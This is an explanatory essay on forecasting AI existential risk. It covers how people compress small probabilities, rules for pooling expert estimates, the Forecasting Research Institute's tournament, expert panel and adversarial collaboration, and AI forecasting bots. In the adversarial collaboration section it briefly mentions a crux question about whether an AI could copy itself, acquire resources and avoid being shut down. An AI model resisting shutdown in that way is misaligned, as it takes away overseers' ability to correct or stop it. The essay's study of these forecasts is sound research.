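Other reasons on the list are mostly noise. Anchoring, Ed's kind of modesty, and making a number up can all change a person's estimate without changing what she believes about AI. A made-up number can be much further off for a probability than for most other quantities, because a tiny probability has no lower limit that the guesser can be sure of. By contrast, someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still be sure that it is more than 10,000 and fewer than 20 billion.

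Titotal also lists groupthink and biases such as wishfully avoiding bad news. Groupthink seems a poor explanation for a wide range of answers, since people who copy each other should end up closer together. But it could explain why separate communities settle on different numbers, and could make one community look more certain than it should be.

Real disagreement should persist after a change in the question and a long discussion. Karger described a later project in which sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and worried forecasters who put it at 25% spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged, which careless arithmetic can't easily explain.

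The lower half of the ten-billionfold range is less interesting, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 billion and someone who puts it at 1 in a million are both practically certain that AI won't kill everyone by 2030. Their estimates differ by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative. That seems right for the difference between those two estimates, but too strong for the difference between 0.1% and 25%.

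### Medians, averages and stages

A few careless answers have little effect on a median, but a distortion that everyone shares shifts it. If every participant in the tournament had compressed the log-odds scale with a slope of 0.6, undoing this would lower the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 3% to 0.3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.009%. The experts' figure would then be about 33 times the superforecasters', instead of 8 times.

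A single high answer can dominate an average. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but at least one of them answered 10%. With 89 superforecasters, one such answer puts the average above 0.1%, a thousand times the median. If that person had a good reason for the 10%, the average includes important information that the median leaves out, but if they only meant "unlikely", the average mostly reflects one poorly chosen number.

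Very low answers barely affect an ordinary average, but they can dominate an average on a logarithmic scale. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. Analysts who use a geometric mean have to change the zeros, as Bates did, or leave them out. Leaving them out discards the most optimistic answers, including any from people who were only rounding down.

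Breaking an event into stages can spare people from judging a probability near zero. An event with a probability of about 0.1% could require ten stages with a probability of 50% each, and compression doesn't affect an answer of 50%. But if the event required three stages of 10% each, someone with a slope of 0.6 would report 21% for each and get 0.9%, nine times the correct probability. When the stages are likely, the estimate comes out too low, as Yudkowsky warned. With six stages of 90% each, the same person would get 24% instead of 53%.

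### Which estimates are too high

A slope describes a person's answers on average, and individual answers vary around it, so it doesn't show that every published estimate of AI risk should be lowered. Two experts might both say 2%. One may have just heard the question for the first time and wanted a number that sounded low, while the other may have spent a year on it and rejected both 0.2% and 20%. The formula would lower both estimates to 0.15%.

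The correction also raises high estimates. It changes Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to 99.99998%. Anyone who wants to use it against an estimate of 5% but not in support of Yampolskiy's needs some other reason to think the risk is low.

*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that stretching a forecast away from 50% also makes it worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%. Correcting for a slope of 0.6 would have lowered the superforecasters' estimate that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad from 2.3% to 0.2%, and AI then won it. So a low estimate isn't always too high. Participants' track records can't be used to decide whose estimates to adjust, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between their short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

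Karger suggests testing people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, to find out which kinds of question produce the most accurate answers. He acknowledges that extinction, unlike lightning, has no base rate. Still, an expert can check her own estimate now by restating it. If she believes the risk is 2%, she should be equally comfortable saying 1 in 50, and should think catastrophe is 6,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning. If any of these sounds wrong to her, she should think more before publishing a number.

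## Combining the estimates of several experts

Suppose four experts have restated their estimates in this way and are happy with them, but their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. A reader who wants one number could treat these as four possible values of the risk and give each a probability of 25%. The averaging rule turns this second-order distribution into a credence of 15.3%.

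Averaging the four estimates is legitimate if she thinks she should defer to one of the four people but has no idea which. If she learned that it was the fourth person, she would adopt that person's estimate of 50%, and likewise for the others, so her probability is the average by Miller's principle and the law of total probability. Without some belief of this kind, the list is only a record of what four people think.

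The spread of opinion on a panel also depends on who is on it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. If everyone gave their group's figure, a panel with 11 people from each group would average about 10%, but one with 2 concerned members and 20 sceptics would average 1.9%. That difference comes from who was invited, which isn't evidence about AI. The opinions also don't look like scattered measurements of one quantity. A bell curve fitted to the log odds of two equal groups would peak at about 1.7%, a figure that both groups reject.

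When experts forecast a quantity, each can report a full distribution, which separates each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts for such forecasts. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Across all questions of this type, 49% of the total variation came from the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between them, so looking only at their best guesses would miss about half of it. For a yes-or-no event, an expert's single probability should already include her own uncertainty.

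### Average, median and geometric mean of odds

The ordinary average of the four estimates is 15.3%. The median is the average of the middle two, which is 5.5%. The third method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and because there are four experts, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. This is about 0.033, or a probability of 3.2%. Averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives the same answer.

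The first row of this table shows the original estimates, and each later row changes one of them.

| Estimates | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| one in a billion instead of 0.1% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 99.99% instead of 50% | 27.8% | 5.5% | 24.6% |
| 40% instead of 10% | 22.8% | 20.5% | 4.8% |

A very confident optimist hardly affects the average but can pull the geometric mean close to zero. A very confident pessimist has a large effect on both. The median doesn't change in either case, but it nearly quadruples when one of the middle experts changes her mind.

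Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used a geometric mean to combine its six forecasters' estimates for AI as a possible precursor of existential catastrophe. The estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the combined figure was 9.7%. The average would have been 17.3% and the median 13%. Samotsvety calls its figure a geometric mean of probabilities, but 9.7% is the probability that corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean of the six probabilities is 8.7%, and the geometric mean of the six probabilities of the opposite outcome is 81.2%, which together make only about 90%. Dividing 8.7% by this total gives 9.7%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) includes this rescaling in its definition of logarithmic pooling, the general name for the method.

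### Which rule to use

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The case for the average is easier to see when the estimates are further apart. If one mushroom expert says there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly and another says one in a million, the average is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. Someone who thinks either expert may have identified the mushroom correctly shouldn't eat it.

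But the first expert may have said 50% because he had never seen such a mushroom, while the second recognised it at once. In that case the average, 25%, is far too high, because averaging gives a 50% based on ignorance the same weight as a 50% based on evidence.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense than the average if the experts are all estimating the same figure and their errors are multiplicative. If the best estimate is 1% and two experts are wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they will say 0.1% and 10%. The average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds is almost exactly 1%. Some of the error in estimates of tiny probabilities is probably multiplicative.

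Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the reader combines their estimates or the reader updates the combined estimate. Suppose all four experts see something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, so each multiplies her odds by four. The geometric mean of their odds also rises by a factor of four, and the pooled probability goes from 3.2% to 11.5%. A median with a single middle expert has the same property, because the update leaves the experts in the same order. The average doesn't, since it is 28.8% if the experts update first, but updating the old average of 15.3% gives 41.9%.

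If one of the four experts is assumed to be right, the correct answer is 41.9%. The experts who thought a catastrophe more likely also thought this evidence more likely, so observing it is a reason to trust them more. The weight on the expert at 50% should rise from 25% to 43%, and averaging the updated estimates with the new weights gives 41.9%. The average therefore handles new evidence correctly as long as the reader also updates her trust in each expert, which a geometric mean with fixed weights does not allow.

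The average also works better when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction, 19% to permanent disempowerment without extinction and 80% to neither, while another gives 19%, 1% and 80%. They agree that the probability of existential catastrophe is 20%. But taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling gives about 4.9% each for extinction and disempowerment, so the pooled probability of catastrophe is 9.8%. Splitting catastrophe into two outcomes shouldn't halve a probability that both experts agree on. The averages are 10%, 10% and 80%, which preserve the agreed 20%. Murphy and colleagues likewise switched from medians to averages for questions about several scenarios, because medians might not add up to 100%.

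For AI risk, the choice depends mainly on whether experts disagree because of noise or because they believe different theories. The two camps in the collaboration seem to believe different theories, so someone who can't choose between them should average their estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each camp. The average is about 10% if she trusts them equally, and about 2% if she gives the concerned camp a weight of one tenth.

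### Making a pooled forecast more extreme

The right combined estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. An expert who has seen only one toss, which landed heads, should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts both say 2/3 after seeing the same toss, the right combined estimate is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, because the coin has landed heads twice. Every rule in the table gives 2/3 in both cases.

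Moving a pooled forecast further from 50% is called extremizing, and forecasters often do it by multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than one. Getting from 2/3 to 3/4 takes a factor of about 1.58. Without this correction, the pooled forecast is underconfident when the experts have seen different tosses, because events it gives a probability of 2/3 happen 3/4 of the time. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), earlier work showed that averages of probabilities are underconfident in general.

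Extremizing can also make a combined forecast worse. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that if forecasters have different amounts of information, moving one kind of average slightly towards the nearer extreme is more likely to improve it than to make it worse, but improvement isn't guaranteed. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) formally justifies extremizing forecasts of quantities, and finds that knowing the experts' starting point changes what combining their forecasts can achieve.

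The starting point matters a lot for rare events. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%. If each started at 50%, both found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and combining it gives odds of 1/19 × 1/19, or a probability of 0.28%. If each started at 1%, both found evidence that raised their odds about fivefold, and applying both increases gives 21.5%. In each case the combined evidence should move the estimate further from where the experts began, but the usual method moves it away from 50%, which is the wrong direction if they started at 1%.

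Experts on AI catastrophe disagree about what probability to start from, and most of them have read many of the same arguments. Extremizing their estimates would therefore require assumptions about where they started and how much of their evidence is independent. Neither assumption seems safe enough to justify extremizing by default.

### Experts who listen to one another

Shared evidence also means that a large panel may be less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the errors in n experts' log odds are equally large on average, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their log odds is then only as reliable as the average of

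n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 339 is worth about five independent experts. Adding more can never bring this above 1/ρ, which is also five.

Deference can make the problem worse. Suppose one researcher has studied AI risk for years and puts it at 20%, and nine colleagues would each say 2% on their own. The average of the ten independent estimates is 3.8%. But if each colleague gives the researcher's estimate a weight of 80%, they all report 16.4%, and the average rises to 16.8%. Ten people now seem to agree closely, although the researcher's estimate accounts for 82% of the weight in that average.

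The colleagues may be right to defer, but it is a mistake to treat their answers as ten separate findings, or to extremize them because so many people agree. Liam Robins's estimate of 17.42% already gives the superforecasters' 0.88% a weight of 60%. Someone who averaged the two figures to give both sides equal weight would get 9.15%, in which the superforecasters have a weight of 80%. To weight the two views equally, they would need to use 42.22%, Robins's own estimate before he gave any weight to the superforecasters' figure.

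Anyone who combined Samotsvety's estimate with the one from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, would partly be counting Metaculus twice. One Samotsvety forecaster's comment on AI begins with figures from Metaculus, and similar figures appear in a comment on the risk of a third world war.

Forecasts from different AI systems may also not be independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%. Models from the same company presumably share much of their training, and all four may have drawn on the same human forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters.

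Adding forecasters can make a pooled forecast worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on ordinary questions. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

### A model with a layer for expert disagreement

Researchers in the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive model of Carlsmith's six premises that explicitly represents expert disagreement. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall estimate was 9.15%.

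For each premise, the model then treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a larger population of possible opinions and fits a second-order distribution, a bell curve, to their log odds. It repeatedly draws a probability for each premise from these curves and multiplies them together, as Bates did, to get a distribution of overall probabilities. In one example, about half of these were below 1% and about a tenth were above 15%.

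The researchers interpret this as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%. That doesn't fit the reviewers' own median of 9.15%. The most likely reason is that the model draws each premise independently, which is also the reason Sevilla gave for Bates's survey.

As the curves in the model get wider, the median result falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, although the average hardly changes. The average falls slightly because the model holds the median of each premise fixed. Widening a curve then pulls its average towards 50%, and four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above that. The researchers call the apparent drop in risk an illusion and point out that the median risk rises instead if survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right.

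In the earlier example, two independent factors, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, had a product with a median of 9% and an average of 25%. If the factors are the chances that two safeguards fail, and a catastrophe requires both to fail, that product is the risk. If the factors are instead the chances that the safeguards work, and survival requires both to work, the median risk is 91% and the average is 75%. Uncertainty about the factors lowers the median in the first case and raises it in the second, but changes neither average. For a decision, the researchers recommend reducing the distribution to its average.

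A further layer combines this result with an outside view. Users judge how far AI risk resembles five other subjects, including past predictions of extinction, past predictions about technology and the arrival of new species that displaced old ones. They then choose how much weight to give these comparisons relative to Carlsmith's argument. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would have given the outside view more influence than the default setting did. Two people with different totals can use the model to find out whether they disagree about a premise or about how far to trust arguments of this kind, though they can't use it to determine which weights are right.

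### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest recent set of expert forecasts of AI catastrophe comes from the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025, surveying highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained many of their answers in writing.

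The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and the institute's later article on AI forecasters gives the experts' overall medians.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
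|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the median is 12.5 times as high under rapid progress. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% probability to AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050.

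The law of total probability does not give a consistent estimate of how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only cases, the 2030 figures would require a weight on rapid progress of (0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 24%. The same calculation gives 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. These weights should be equal, because the scenarios describe progress by 2030 whichever deadline the question has.

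The panel's scenarios include moderate progress as well as slow and rapid. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarise all three in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Panellists choose the scenario that best matches the world, so the three cover every possibility only when taken together.

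The moderate scenario could explain the changing weights. In an earlier survey, the experts on average gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, leaving 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the overall medians would fit if the risk under moderate progress were about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. All three figures are between those for slow and rapid progress, so the table doesn't show that the panel's answers are inconsistent.

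Those weights are doubtful. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that respondents had to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone should answer 30% for "slow" whether they are certain that 30% of panellists will choose it or think this only slightly more likely than not. The answer is therefore a predicted share of votes, and the institute changed its report to say so. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which might lead people to expect more. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the wording "best matching" covers even slower worlds and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

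Medians can break the law of total probability even when every expert obeys it and there are only two cases. Here are three imaginary experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Probability of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 2% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Second expert | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Third expert | 1% | 20% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Median | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1.9% |

Applying the law of total probability to the first three medians gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, almost three times the median overall risk. The two figures differ because the medians come from different experts. The second expert gave the median risk under rapid progress, while the third gave the median probability of rapid progress.

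Averaging each column gives inconsistent estimates. The average risk under rapid progress is 10.7%, which would imply an overall risk of 5.8%, but the average overall risk is 4.8%. To make the averages consistent, the reader has to weight each expert's conditional estimate by the probability that expert gives the condition. This lowers the average risk under rapid progress to 8.5%, because the first expert, who thinks rapid progress is very likely, also thinks it is fairly safe.

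It is safer to do the calculation for each person first and combine the results afterwards. For example, to estimate how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

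## What forecasting studies have measured

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before it set up the expert panel. The tournament produced the best-known comparison of superforecasters with AI experts, and the institute has now scored some of the forecasts.

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. Over four stages they made forecasts of their own and revised them in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Nobody could wait until 2100 for a prize, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

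| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The relative gap is widest for the earliest date, but estimates as low as one in a million also depend most on how people use the probability scale.

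Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. If their medians are a fair guide, they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Teams that doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases or weapons not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

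Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement about AI may be about how dangerous the world is in general. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists.

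Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another would have preferred calls to written comments. Dropout probably also made persuasion harder, since about half of the experts left, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

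Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. However, people who think the danger will arrive suddenly, with systems that don't exist yet, would likely make forecasts with the same pattern.

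### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

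On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
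| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may therefore have done better on the AI questions partly because they expected technology in general to change quickly, and less because they knew about AI.

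Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction until extinction happened.

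The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust, but the two were almost uncorrelated. But most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the institute could have missed a correlation with accuracy on AI questions.

### Predicting other people's answers

When the outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, researchers can still check whether the forecaster understands what other informed people think. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose adding such measures to ordinary scores. In the tournament's version, called reciprocal scoring, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts, with closer predictions earning higher scores. Having to predict the conclusions of careful people is meant to encourage participants to study the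 question carefully too.

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether this holds for long-range forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know their colleagues well.

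Reciprocal scoring may also favour low estimates automatically. Suppose the group's median is 0.38% and two people each assume that everyone agrees with them. If one puts the risk at 0.1%, her prediction is off by about 0.3 percentage points, but if the other puts it at 30%, his is off by almost 30. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts. These believers misjudged how unusual their views were, but they could still be right about AI. Reciprocal scoring gives no credit for noticing something that everyone else has missed.

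### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive discussion, an adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI risk and sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the 22 participants spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

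The worried and sceptical participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable wouldn't count. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

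The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. In their example of a useful crux, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to her current one, as they should (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%).

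One way to measure the value of such a question is to calculate how much its answer should improve a forecaster's expected logarithmic score. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would give her a perfect score, and the crux provides about 5% of that improvement. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as knowing the outcome.

A question can be informative to both groups and still leave them far apart. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one member from each group, the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics cared about such demonstrations because they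 distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants would be reassured by years of progress without such abilities.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of a bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, or very low human well-being.

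This continues the pattern in the tournament, where the ratio between the groups' estimates shrank as the deadline moved further away. This result doesn't show that the groups nearly agree about extinction, because the thousand-year question included many outcomes that people could survive. The sceptics were still concerned about AI, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Finding questions that would change an estimate

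A related project asked individual experts what would change their minds, whereas the collaboration began with people who disagreed. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. Each answer could lead to further questions, producing a tree with conditional probabilities on its branches. This resembles Pearl's account of being unsure of a probability, since each branch is a possible event that would change the estimate.

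The researchers used the interviews to write 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their views. A question about an alarming event scores low on this measure if the event almost certainly won't happen.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. On average, knowing the answer was 6.3% as informative as knowing whether extinction would happen. The figure was 3.6% for a question on whether AI systems would take over part of the administration of a country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year. It was 0.28% for the most informative of ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as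 informative as the popular ones.

Eight people is a very small sample, and they made many of these forecasts quickly. The experts and superforecasters seemed to want different evidence. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts put more value on whether researchers would succeed at alignment. If this difference holds up, a good result in alignment research could reassure the experts without much effect on the superforecasters, whose estimates were already low.

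### AI progress since the tournament

The 2025 scoring included few AI questions, and all of them ended by the middle of that year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was a serious possibility by 2030, has compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

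These forecasts underestimated AI's progress and revenue by a wide margin. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

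Even forecasts made a few months ahead could be badly wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Todd chose the forecasts in his comparison himself, and only some were formal, so it isn't a controlled study. Many of the results also have a common cause, because many forecasters expected AI progress to slow down and it instead kept to the faster trend that began around 2024. Todd says he corrected for this by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. Not all of his own forecasts were too low, and he may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

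### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. The main evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions, which more often require a judgement about a single unusual event.

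Parity means that the differences are too small to separate from chance. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a difference at least this large would be common if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That does not prove they are equal. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

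Wilson's comparison, which tested people and bots at the same time, gave a similar result. The professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points, which was far from statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A year earlier, the bots had been 20 points behind.

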